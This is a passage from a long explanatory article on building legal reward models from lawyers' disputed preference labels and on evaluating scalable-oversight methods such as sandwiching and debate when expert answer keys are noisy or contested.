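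None of these studies had lawyers choose between two statements of a holding, and there appears to be no published agreement rate for that task. The tasks in *JudgmentBench* are mostly advice, drafting and document analysis, and only one of the 30 is classed as case law research. The nearest evidence is in *From Judgments to Issues*, whose two annotators agreed least about how general a statement of a legal issue should be, although their scores were usually within a point of each other. The broad and narrow summaries of *Dunn* also differ in how general they are.

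## Building legal reward models from disputed labels

A developer who pays lawyers to compare case summaries can limit the damage from bad labels by, for example, asking more lawyers about each pair, changing the training objective or letting lawyers call a tie. Each remedy suits a particular kind of disagreement, and some make another kind worse.

### Majority votes

The simplest remedy is to ask several lawyers and keep the majority's choice. If three lawyers each pick the worse summary 20% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong whenever at least two of them are:

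3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

If lawyers each mislabel 20% of pairs by accident, and do so independently, a majority vote of three lowers the error rate to 10.4%. With five lawyers, it would fall to 5.8%. Voting works well against accidental errors because two lawyers seldom make one on the same pair.

Majority voting does not correct mistakes that most lawyers share. In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs, single labels gave about 78 errors, 60 of them in the 100 pairs where most annotators missed a specialist exception. With three lawyers voting on each pair, only about one error would remain among the 900 easy pairs, but errors would rise from 60 to about 65 among the hard pairs, which most needed an expert. The labels would also cost the developer three times as much.

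Voting also hides how close a choice was. If 90% of lawyers prefer one summary, a majority vote of three lawyers will favor it 97.2% of the time. A reward model trained on those majority labels would learn a gap of 3.55 between the two summaries' scores, whereas training on the lawyers' individual choices would give a gap of 2.20.

*Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) argues that asking one annotator repeatedly is mathematically equivalent to asking several with the same average error rate, which would help projects that can afford only one expert. The argument holds for random errors, but its model leaves out correlated biases. A landlords' lawyer who thinks the narrow summary of *Dunn* is more accurate will probably choose it every time.

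### Second labels or new pairs

With a budget of 3,000 labels, a developer could label 3,000 pairs once or 1,000 pairs three times. If 20% of labels are randomly flipped, the earlier formula implies that, for close pairs, 3,000 single labels are worth about 1,080 clean ones, while 1,000 majority labels are worth only about 630. By this measure, single labels are better at any flip rate below 50%, because a majority vote uses three labels but is worth at most 2.25 single ones. Keeping all three labels instead of the vote would recover the lost information, but the reward model would still train on a third as many pairs.

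*Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) reached a similar conclusion for tasks where items are cheap, labels are expensive and annotators are good enough. *ActiveLab* (2023) found that relabelling some items seemed vital once more than 20% of labels were wrong. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because ActiveLab's software chose which items to relabel. *Clean or Annotate* (2021) also directs second labels to items that are likely to be mislabelled. A few well-chosen second labels can be worth paying for even when labelling every item three times is not.

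More pairs don't help if their labels are poor. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), adding 12 million uncurated preference pairs to a smaller starting set brought almost no improvement. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on about 290,000 curated pairs, beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion. Each human label cost between $0.10 and $0.70. Labels from lawyers who have to read an opinion first will cost far more, which makes careful selection more valuable.

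*Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) found that the most useful pairs to label were those the model scored similarly. But the study used a program in place of human annotators and assumed that every pair cost the same to label. Lawyers would probably take longer over such pairs and disagree about them more, so it is unclear whether these are the best pairs for them to label.

A developer needs second labels to measure how noisy the data are, whatever the best choice for training. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that no method can reliably identify flips on close pairs from one label each. If 20% of labels are flips, a label that goes against a 99% preference is a flip 96% of the time, but one that goes against a 60% preference is a flip only 27% of the time. A sensible plan would be to label most training pairs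 once and get several independent labels for a random sample of training pairs and for every test pair.

### Losses that allow for flips

A developer can also leave the labels alone and change the loss. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, did this for direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The same correction works for reward models. The ordinary loss for a label that names a over b is:

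L(a over b) = −log σ(r(a) − r(b))

In DPO, r depends on how much more probable the model makes a response than it was before training. If the developer assumes a flip rate of ε, the robust loss is:

[(1 − ε) × L(a over b) − ε × L(b over a)] / (1 − 2ε)

When ε is 0.2, this is 1.33 times the loss for the recorded label minus 0.33 times the loss for the opposite label. Suppose the annotator meant to choose response a over response b. The recorded label matches that choice 80% of the time and reverses it 20% of the time, so the average weight on L(a over b) is 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 1, and the average weight on L(b over a) is 0.2 × 1.33 − 0.8 × 0.33 = 0. The average loss is therefore the same as it would be with clean labels.

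This depends on knowing the flip rate. If a share q of the labels names a, training settles on a preference of (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε). The table applies this to a pair with a true preference of 90% and a true flip rate of 20%, so that 74% of labels name the better response:

| Assumed flip rate | Inferred preference | Inferred gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74% | 1.05 |
| 10% | 80% | 1.39 |
| 20% | 90% | 2.20 |
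| 25% | 98% | 3.89 |
| 30% | Over 100% | No limit |

The gap between the scores is still too small if the assumed noise rate is too low, and exaggerated if the rate is too high. At an assumed rate of 30%, which is too high, the loss keeps falling as the scores move apart, so training never converges. *ROPO* (2024) points out that robust DPO is guaranteed to tolerate noise only when the assumed rate exactly equals the true one.

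The correction can work well when flips are random. Chowdhury and colleagues trained a model to write positive film reviews after flipping 40% of the preferences. Its reviews earned an average reward of 0.88 with ordinary DPO and 0.99 with robust DPO, the same as with clean labels. For a separate reward model, the correction raised the result from 0.78 to 0.94. They also tried assumed flip rates from 10% to 40% on HH-RLHF, a real dataset whose true rate is unknown, and got the best results with 10%. The rate that gives the best results may not be the true one, but this is another reason to doubt that Pan and colleagues' 39% is the flip rate for that dataset.

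Correcting for label noise can increase error when the labels are clean. In simulations by Luo and colleagues, robust DPO reduced the error in the learned preferences from 0.563 to 0.303 when 20% of labels were flipped, but raised it from 0.162 to 0.445 when none were.

Robust losses also fail to correct for tastes that annotators share. When Luo and colleagues made label flips depend on an irrelevant feature, robust DPO estimated the size of the preferences more accurately, but not their direction. For example, if annotators' liking for broad statements leaves the narrow summary of *Dunn* with only 38% of the choices, correcting for an assumed 20% flip rate lowers that share to 30%, which makes the reward model more confident in the wrong order.

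Newer methods try to identify the wrong labels instead of assuming one error rate for all of them. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that each pair's label is flipped, using features such as response length and the gap between the responses' scores. Luo and colleagues give each label a weight and lower it when the model's prediction strongly contradicts the label. When they trained a small language model this way with 10% to 30% of the labels flipped at random, an automated judge preferred its answers to those of a model trained by ordinary DPO on the unflipped labels 53% to 55% of the time. Against the same baseline, robust DPO's win rate fell from 49% to 40% as flips increased, even though it was given the true flip rate.

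But the new method caught only about 30% of the flips, and at most half of the labels it marked as suspicious were flips. In a legal dataset, some suspicious labels would come from the few specialists who noticed a missing exception. Reducing the weight of those labels would remove some of the most valuable information in the data.

### Soft labels

A soft label records the share of annotators who preferred each response. If seven lawyers out of ten prefer the narrow summary of *Dunn*, the loss becomes:

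0.7 × L(narrow over broad) + 0.3 × L(broad over narrow)

The loss is lowest at a reward gap of 0.85, which corresponds to a 70% preference for the narrow summary. Training on the ten individual labels would give the same result, so soft labels are an improvement only over a majority vote or an adjudicated label, which would record only that the narrow summary won.

Soft labels suit legitimate disagreement, but they count annotators' mistakes as opinions. They also require many annotators for each comparison. If 70% of all lawyers prefer the narrow summary, three lawyers chosen at random will be unanimous 37% of the time, and their soft label will wrongly show no disagreement.

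A reward model that gives each summary a single score also can't distinguish between two kinds of 50–50 split. Lawyers may split evenly because the two summaries are interchangeable, or because half of them strongly prefer one and half strongly prefer the other. In both cases, the model gives the summaries equal scores. A model that predicts the whole distribution of ratings could distinguish the two cases.

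*Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) tried to predict the distribution of annotators' ratings from the items alone. The predicted spread of ratings had a moderate positive correlation with the actual spread. The models were less accurate on items that annotators held opposing views about, and often underestimated the opposition. The study used graded ratings, not legal preference pairs, but this weakness would matter in law, because a developer would most want the model to predict opposing views of a holding. The study recommends assigning more annotators to items that are likely to divide them and fewer to the rest.

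### Rubrics and ties

Lawyers who agree about each quality of a summary can still disagree about which quality matters most. Two lawyers might agree that the broad summary of *Dunn* is more useful for later cases and that the narrow one is closer to the facts, but choose different summaries. With a rubric, lawyers judge each quality separately and a published rule sets the weights, so the developer can see what the lawyers agree on. Whoever writes the rule chooses the weights for everyone, though, and lawyers may still disagree with that choice. LP-Eval's rubric, for example, would favour the broad summary. A rubric also helps less when lawyers disagree about one of the qualities, such as whether a detail is relevant.

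Some pairs are too close for any rule to separate, and forcing annotators to choose produces random labels. If annotators can call a tie, the developer can either drop the pair or train on it with a soft label of 50%. The soft label trains the reward model to keep the two scores close together, which dropping the pair would not do. For *Dunn*, it could help prevent a reward model from learning from other pairs to treat breadth as quality.

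Lawyers may call a tie for different reasons, however. The summaries may be equally good, each may suit a different purpose, or the lawyer may not know the field well enough to judge. In the last case the lawyer is abstaining, so the pair should go to another lawyer instead of entering the data as a tie. Lawyers will also differ in how readily they call ties, just as the French experts differed in how readily they said yes.

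### LegalRewardBench

LegalRewardBench, a September 2026 dataset from *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, combines several of these ideas. The paper starts with 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, each with a reference answer and a supporting passage from a guide for judges.

The researchers gave four language models six sets of passages for each question. Three sets contained the supporting passage among nine others, and three excluded it and everything else on the same topic. The models produced 2,400 responses. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, recorded whether each response attempted an answer or abstained. It then judged whether each attempted answer was faithful to the passages, correct and complete.

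With four responses to each question and set of passages, there were six possible pairs each time and 3,600 in all. An ordered rule decided the preferences. When the supporting passage was present, a response that attempted an answer beat one that abstained. If both attempted an answer, the more faithful one won, then the correct one, then the complete one, with the first difference deciding. When the passage was missing, only abstaining counted, and it beat any answer. The researchers discarded 2,380 pairs as ties and kept 1,220:

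| What decided the preference | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Answering beat abstaining | 610 |
| Abstaining beat answering | 347 |
| Faithfulness | 169 |
| Correctness | 56 |
| Completeness | 38 |

In 957 of the 1,220 pairs (78%), the preference depends only on whether a response attempted an answer. In the other 263, the choice is between two answers, like a lawyer's choice between two summaries of *Dunn*.

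Lawyers could reasonably reject parts of the rule. When the supporting passage is present, the rule ranks a wrong answer above a statement that the passages are insufficient. It also ranks a fully supported answer with the wrong conclusion above a correct answer that adds one unsupported detail. These cases may not be rare, because about a fifth of the answers attempted with the supporting passage present were unfaithful, incorrect or incomplete.

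The researchers trained several reward models with DPO. The first version of the legal data had a strong length bias. Answers averaged 94 tokens when preferred and 104 when rejected, while abstentions averaged 12 and 11. The researchers scored each response by the probability the model assigned to it. The usual method, summing the log-probabilities of the tokens, favours short responses, so they averaged over tokens when testing on LegalRewardBench. They also had a model rewrite many of the shorter responses to make the lengths more similar.

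The researchers compared different sets of training data for two of these models. The table shows how often each resulting model scored the preferred response higher. The general data are 1,600 non-legal pairs that also test whether answers stick to the passages provided.

| Training data | Gemma 2-2B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.8% | 59.3% |
| Original legal pairs | 63.6% | 61.9% |
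| General pairs | 66.4% | 67.6% |
| General and original legal pairs | 65.7% | 66.0% |
| Length-balanced legal pairs | 81.1% | 81.8% |
| General and length-balanced legal pairs | 81.4% | 84.9% |

The original legal pairs helped less than the general ones, while the length-balanced pairs raised accuracy by about 20 points. But the rewriting that balanced length also replaced every abstention that had lost to an answer with a confident answer written without the passages. The affected pairs, half of the dataset, now tested whether a reward model could spot an unsupported answer. Test pairs were rewritten by the same model, so part of the gain may come from recognising the rewriting model's style.

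Results on other legal questions suggest that some of the improvement was real. After training, Ministral-8B's accuracy rose from 54.2% to 70.4% on 500 questions about American housing law. Before training, it almost always preferred "yes", but afterwards it distinguished between the two answers much better. Its gain on 117 bar exam questions, from 56.4% to 60.7%, could easily be due to chance. Two Qwen models gained at most 2.6 points on either test.

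Length remained a problem. The researchers reviewed 40 of Ministral-8B's mistakes on the general test, and in 55% of them the model preferred a less complete answer, usually a shorter one. A reward model with this bias might favour a summary of *Dunn* that left out the landlord's knowledge of the loose step.

### Agreement among models

To check the labels, the researchers had three other models relabel all 2,400 responses and applied the same rule to the new labels. The preferred response stayed the same in 1,119 pairs (91.7%) and switched in 15 (1.2%). The other 86 pairs became ties.

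The overall figure depends heavily on the easy pairs. The new labels preserved 99.8% of the 957 pairs where the choice was between answering and abstaining. That means they preserved only about 164 of the 263 comparisons between two answers, or 62%. Most of the others became ties, so the models' labels rarely favored opposite answers but often differed on whether either answer was better.

Even perfect agreement between models would not show what lawyers prefer. The four judges used the same instructions and reference answers, and similar training data may have given them similar tendencies. They also did not evaluate the rule that turns their labels into preferences. If that rule wrongly ranks an incorrect answer above an honest abstention, every model that labels the two responses accurately will produce the same bad preference pair.

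Models can agree with one another without agreeing with people. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), two human annotators and five models labelled 90 items about astronomy research. Every pair of models agreed with each other more than any model agreed with either human. The humans' kappa with each other was only 0.17 and one of them was not an expert, so this doesn't show that the models were wrong. But agreement among models can look reassuring even when there is no reliable human standard to check it against.

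Adding lawyers would help but would not catch every error. *AltRA-Test* (2026) proposes a test of whether a model can replace human annotators when each person has labelled only a few items. Like any test that relies on human labels, it can't detect a bias that the humans and the model share, such as a preference for longer answers.

The researchers call for legal experts to check a representative subset of LegalRewardBench. The most useful subset would include many of the 263 comparisons between two answers and some of the 2,380 discarded ties, where the answers may differ in ways that lawyers care about. A random sample of 200 pairs would measure the lawyers' agreement with the labels to within about seven percentage points. At least two lawyers should judge each pair without seeing the existing label, because otherwise nobody could tell a wrong label from a pair that is hard to judge.

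### What a legal preference dataset should publish

A developer can choose between these remedies only if the dataset records more than the winning response. Five kinds of information would help:

| What to publish | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Each annotator's label, including ties and abstentions, under a consistent pseudonym | How closely lawyers split, and whether some are stricter than others |
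| Qualifications, jurisdiction, field and usual clients | Whether disagreement follows expertise or professional interest |
| The full instructions and any revisions | Which disagreements come from unclear or changing rules |
| Repeat labels on a random sample, from the same lawyers and from others | How many labels are slips or changes of mind |
| Adjudication records, with reasons, for some agreed pairs as well as disputed ones | Which labels were errors and which were defensible |

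Pseudonyms matter because they show which labels came from the same annotator, and each annotator labels many items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that a reliable comparison needed more raters when the analysis accounted for each rater's behaviour across items than when it treated the labels as unconnected. The best number of raters rose from 40 to 100 in one case and from 9 to 20 in another.

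Readers could identify lawyers in a small field from their published qualifications, so a dataset may have to use broad categories, such as "more than ten years in property law".

For the *Dunn* pair, the record might show that two lawyers who represent landlords chose the narrow summary and one who represents injured people chose the broad one. It might also show that all three made the same choices a month later and that the adjudicator found both summaries defensible. A developer could then train on the pair with a soft label or treat it as a tie, and would have no reason to count the minority choice as a flipped label.

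## Scalable oversight when the experts disagree

Most people who use a legal AI system can't check its answers. A tenant who asks whether *Dunn* covers an icy car park can't tell whether the reply states the case too broadly. Scalable oversight is meant for people in that position. Researchers who develop an oversight method use experts' labels in two ways. They can use them as the supervision that the method is meant to match, as when a developer trains a model to judge summaries by showing it the ones that lawyers preferred. They also use labels as the answer key, scoring the method by how often its verdicts match them.

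Many correct labels may outweigh a wrong one in the training data, but a random mistake in the test's answer key lowers the score of a method that got the question right. If the same lawyers supply both sets of labels, the method can learn a preference they share and then score higher on the test for following it.

### Sandwiching and debate

Researchers call the usual experiment sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and that of experts. Ajeya Cotra proposed it in 2021. The non-experts try to get good answers from the model without the experts' help, and researchers then use the experts' answers to measure how well the non-experts did. For *Dunn*, people with no legal training might question a model about the opinion and choose the better of two summaries, and the researchers would compare their choices with lawyers'.

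Bowman and colleagues ran an early scalable oversight experiment in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Participants answered multiple-choice exam questions while chatting with an unreliable model, and did better than the model alone or people without it. The experiment used an existing answer key instead of experts, and the key had flaws. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema and colleagues estimated that about 6.5% of the questions in that exam collection contained an error.

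Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a different method, debate, in 2018. Two models argue for different answers, and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose, because the opponent can point the judge to its weakest part. In a 2023 experiment by Michael and colleagues, people who had read a story debated questions about it in front of judges who had not. The judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Khan and colleagues (2024) used models as the debaters, and human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% without help.

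Debate suits questions about a story because a careful reader can usually settle them from the text. It would also suit the question of whether the landlord in *Dunn* had received a letter, since one model could quote the relevant passage. But if the debate were about whether the holding is broad or narrow, both models could quote genuine passages. The verdict would then depend on the debate judge's own standard or on which model argued better, and an answer key based on one lawyer's view would mark one of two defensible verdicts as wrong.

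Models may argue the losing side of a legal dispute less well than the winning side. In *COURTREASONER*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o Deep Research write the reasoning for American appeal cases, sometimes for the winning side and sometimes for the losing side. Lawyers and paralegals scored the results from 0 to 4. Citation relevance averaged 3.33 for the winning side and 2.42 for the losing side, and argument validity averaged 3.08 and 2.25, respectively.

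The model may have done better on the winning side because it remembered the real opinion or found it online. Han and colleagues tried to prevent this by deleting the most important fact and telling the model not to cite the original case. The winning side still scored 3.00 for citations and 2.65 for arguments. But the published percentages fit only 24 ordinary answers for the winning side and 12 for the losing side, and two complete failures among those 12 account for about half the gap. Losing an appeal also doesn't make a position false. Han and colleagues stress that legal problems often have no single correct answer, so a debate might just lead judges to whatever the court decided.

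### A noisy answer key

Suppose that a test consists of yes-or-no questions, each with one right answer. The judge is right with probability a, and the key is wrong with probability e, independently of the judge. The two match when both are right or both are wrong:

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If the answer key is wrong 20% of the time (e = 0.2), a judge who is right 70% of the time scores 62%, one who is right 85% of the time scores 71%, and a perfect judge scores 80%. An oversight method that raised accuracy from 70% to 85% would therefore appear to raise it by 9 points instead of 15. In general, the noisy key multiplies every difference in accuracy between judges by 1 − 2e.

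Smaller differences take more questions to detect. A researcher would need about 120 questions per group with a perfect key, and about 430 with the noisy one, to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement from 70% to 85% at the usual 5% significance level. Expert labels are expensive, so a study could easily be too small to detect a method that works.

If researchers know how often the key is wrong, they can correct for it:

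a = (measured accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e)

Evaluators rarely know the answer key's error rate precisely. In the French civil law study, one expert's labels differed from the final ones 9% of the time and the other's 25%. If a judge scored 71% against a key, its true accuracy would be 76% if the key had a 9% error rate and 92% if the key had a 25% error rate. The better of two judges should still score higher in a large enough test, provided that their mistakes are unrelated to the key's.

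### When the judge and the key share mistakes

Suppose that the answer key is wrong on 20 of 100 questions, and that an unaided judge is wrong on the same 20 and on ten others. The judge and the key match on the 70 questions where both are right and the 20 where both are wrong. The judge therefore scores 90%, higher than the 80% a perfect judge would score.

An oversight method then helps the judge correct 15 of the mistakes it shares with the answer key. The judge is now right on 85 questions instead of 70, but its score against the key falls from 90% to 75%. A researcher who trusted the key would conclude that the method made the judge less accurate.

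The overlap in this example is extreme, but milder versions could easily occur in law. Suppose the instructions ask for the narrowest rule that explains a judgment, but the lawyers who wrote the answer key preferred broad statements because they are more useful. Non-lawyers might also prefer broad statements because they are easier to follow. In a debate about *Dunn*, one model could point out that the court relied on the letter. Non-lawyers who changed their minds as a result would be marked wrong even though they had followed the instructions.

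A model trained on West headnotes would have a similar advantage on a test based on them. One precaution is to score the model against a second answer key written by people with different training. If the score drops sharply, the model may have learned the first group's habits, though the second key could also be noisier.

### Judging research proposals

Some of the most careful recent work on expert labels comes from AI safety research. Developers hope that models will take over part of this research, which would require models that can tell which projects are worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this ability on 92 pairs of research proposals. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with an experienced researcher's preference in 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers.

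Another Claude model wrote the proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. They discussed their scores in pairs and could revise them. A pair of proposals entered the test only if one researcher felt strongly confident about both and scored them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference became the gold label. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels.

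Baig and colleagues report that, before any filtering, researchers who had not discussed the proposals with each other agreed only 53% of the time, little better than chance. Discussion alone didn't help, since agreement across all confidence levels was 49% afterwards. Keeping only the confident judgments after discussion raised agreement to 68%, and requiring the two-point gap raised it further.

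The human figure of 77% is uncertain. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so Baig and colleagues combined scores from different people. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%. In addition, four proposals each appear in ten pairs. Without those proposals, 52 pairs remain, human agreement falls to about 70%, and Fable 5 scores 62%. The gap between them shrinks from 17 points to eight.

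It is also unclear whether any of the models did better than guessing. On 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%. The 19 models averaged 52%, and their scores varied about as much as 19 sets of coin tosses would. If all 19 had guessed independently, the highest score would be about 60% on average. Fable 5 may have done more than guess, because its score rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 51% and 48%, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

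Noise in the answer key can't explain such low scores. If researchers made independent mistakes at the same rate, agreement of 77% would imply an error rate of about 13%, and a model that always chose the better proposal would score 87%. Fable 5's score of 60% would correspond to a true accuracy of about 64%.

That calculation assumes that one proposal in each pair is better. Baig and colleagues had Fable 5 sort 129 disagreements from the recorded discussions by their main cause. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one did not know about earlier work. These disagreements are the most likely to involve a label that the researcher would withdraw. In another 23%, the researchers had different expectations about unsettled facts, such as how well a technique will generalise. One of them may be wrong, but nobody can yet say which. In 21%, they gave different weight to qualities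 such as importance and novelty, and both may have been reasonable.

Part of the models' mismatch came from applying a different standard. The instructions told everyone to disregard how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, but models often judged proposals on that anyway. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models by an average of 17 points. Ignoring an instruction is a mistake, but it doesn't show that a model is a poor judge of research.

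The most useful mismatches to examine are those where several people agree with the label. In 63 pairs, most of the other researchers' scores supported the gold label, and Fable 5 chose the other proposal in about 23 of these. The model may have missed something the researchers saw, or the researchers may share a taste that has little to do with quality. Rereading those pairs would be more informative than a single score for all 92.

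A higher score would not necessarily mean better judgment either. When Baig and colleagues gave models examples of the researchers' earlier ratings, the models often looked for the researchers' personal habits. One model explained its choice by noting that one researcher "clusters at 3" and marks down projects that rely on synthetic data. With examples, Kimi K3's score rose from 59% to 66%, while Claude Opus 5's fell from 51% to 41%.

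A commenter in an online discussion of *TASTE* estimated that researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including time for discussion, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. The lawyers' quick choices in *JudgmentBench* are open to the same objection.

### Models as judges of legal reasoning

*COURTREASONER* also tested whether models can evaluate legal reasoning in place of lawyers. Five models from 2024 and 2025 scored the AI-written reasoning that the lawyers and paralegals had scored, using the same rubric. The researchers measured how closely each model's ranking of the answers matched the human ranking, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

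The correlations ranged from −0.60 to 0.97, but the lowest came from ten answers and the highest from five. On the larger group of ordinary answers from GPT-4o Deep Research, no model's correlation exceeded 0.30 for any of the rubric's three qualities. Claude 3.7's correlation for the validity of arguments was 0.81 on answers supporting the losing side, but zero on those supporting the winning side. Two of the losing-side answers were complete failures, which may have been easy to spot.

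Disagreement between the human annotators explains only part of the models' weak correlation with human scores. On argument validity in the ordinary answers, two annotators gave the same score 76% of the time, a kappa of about 0.52 given how common each score was. With that much noise, even an ideal judge might reach a correlation of only about 0.7 with one annotator's scores. The five models' correlations were between 0 and 0.29.

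Another reason for the low correlations is that the answers were similar in quality. About 21 of the 24 received a 3 or a 4 for argument validity, so a judge had to make the same fine distinctions as the annotators to rank them in the same order. The low correlations therefore show that a developer couldn't have used these models to choose between two fairly good answers, which is the choice that matters most in close preference pairs. The models might still have caught a seriously bad argument. Models have improved greatly since then, but the small number of answers and their narrow range of quality would limit a new test in the same way.

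### When the model knows more than the expert

A good enough model will sometimes be right where the expert is wrong, and a key made from the expert's labels will count each of those answers as a mistake. Suppose the expert is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions:

| Model | Questions it gets right | Matches with the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100 | 80 |
| Copies the expert exactly | 80 | 100 |
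| Copies the expert, with random slips on 20% of questions | 68 | 80 |
| As accurate as the expert, with unrelated mistakes | 80 | 68 |

When models are ranked by agreement with the expert's labels, an exact copy of the expert comes first, and a model that is always right ties with one that gets 32 questions wrong. Agreement can therefore show that a model resembles the expert, but not that it is better. The test by Xu, Walder and Xu, which compares a model's accuracy with an upper bound on its annotators' accuracy, can sometimes show that the model is better, but only if it has not learned the annotators' mistakes.

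Earlier studies often assumed that experts label better than models. In *Are Expert-Level Language Models Expert-Level Annotators?*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared models' labels with experts' labels in law, finance and biomedicine. The best models matched the experts on about 82% of questions about contract clauses and 47% of questions about the function of a passage in a court decision. Tseng and colleagues concluded that models were, on average, 32 to 43 points behind human experts, but they calculated this gap by subtracting the models' scores from 100, and a second expert would not have scored 100 either.

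They also had three models discuss their disagreements and label the items again. The group did slightly better than its average member but worse than its best one, and Gemini 1.5 Pro tended to switch to the others' answers even when its own were correct. Agreement after discussion can therefore come from deference, as it may have among the law students who revised their labels in the EU legislation study.

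Scoring work by measurable results avoids the problem of expert disagreement. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models and 24 human experts worked on eight AI research problems, choosing which experiments to run and interpreting the results. A separate AI agent carried out the models' experiments, and the score depended on what the work achieved, so no expert had to approve of the choices. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the human baseline, the best expert attempt at each problem, using computing for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

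This doesn't contradict the poor scores on proposals. *TasteVal* gives everyone the same problem and measures how well they work on it, whereas *TASTE* concerns which problem and approach are worth pursuing. Stating a holding is more like choosing a proposal, because nobody can test two statements of the holding in *Dunn* to see which one works.

### Other ways to check a legal answer

Researchers can still rely less on a single expert's overall verdict. Four alternatives would each help with part of a dispute about *Dunn*:

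| Check | What it can settle | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller questions with checkable answers | Whether the landlord had received the letter, and who won | How broadly to state the rule |
| Written reasons | Whether a lawyer misread the opinion or used a different definition of a holding | Which definition is better |
| Later outcomes | Whether the rule covers ice, once a binding court has decided | Whether either statement was wrong before that decision |
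| Review modelled on appeals | Which label the project should use | Whether lawyers outside the project ought to accept it |

Asking smaller questions would reveal many of the mistakes in *COURTREASONER*. Han and colleagues sorted the models' errors into eight types, with percentages that add up to 108, presumably because some answers had more than one type. Factual errors, quotations without a citation, misquotations and wrong citations account for 60 of those 108 points. One model wrote "vast majority" where the witness had said a hundred percent, which anyone with the transcript could catch. Another discussed whether a judgment was enforceable, although the parties had agreed to the judgment and could not appeal it. A non-lawyer given the right question could have found that mistake too, but might not have thought to ask it.

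Written reasons help only if someone checks them against the opinion. The annotators found the models' analyses so consistently coherent that Han and colleagues left coherence out of the rubric, yet more than 60% of the answers contained invalid arguments. Reasons can also help show which standard a judge applied. In *TASTE*, the models' explanations helped reveal that the models were rewarding proposals for answering the question. But an explanation may leave out what caused a choice. For example, a lawyer who prefers narrow holdings out of professional habit may sincerely give a different reason.

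Later outcomes are useful as an answer key because the person who wrote the label doesn't control them. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to research ideas, comparing proposals that models wrote from literature available in 2025 with what researchers published in 2026. The models fell well short, but the comparison favors similarity to human choices, so a better idea that nobody pursued would get no credit.

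Legal outcomes have a similar weakness, because a court's decision records what judges chose. They are a good test of a prediction, such as whether an appeal court will apply *Dunn* to ice, but a poor test of whether a past label was right. If the state's highest court overrules *Dunn* next year, a citator's listing of it as good law today will still have been correct. Appeal decisions may also take years, and they cover an unusual sample of questions because parties tend to settle disputes with an obvious answer.

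A review process modelled on appeals would treat different kinds of mistake differently. American appeal courts generally decide questions of law afresh, but overturn a trial judge's findings of fact only if they are clearly wrong. Similarly, an annotation project could let a panel decide what the instructions mean and have later annotators follow its rulings, while leaving alone any label that an annotator can defend under those instructions. The arbiter in the EU legislation study found this kind of restraint difficult in practice. Like any adjudicator, the panel would also need to review some labels that nobody disputed.

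The panel's rulings would be final for the project but not necessarily correct. Justice Robert Jackson made the same point about the Supreme Court in 1953, writing that it was infallible only because it was final. The panel should be free to rule that both statements of *Dunn*'s breadth are acceptable, in which case the answer key should give credit for either.
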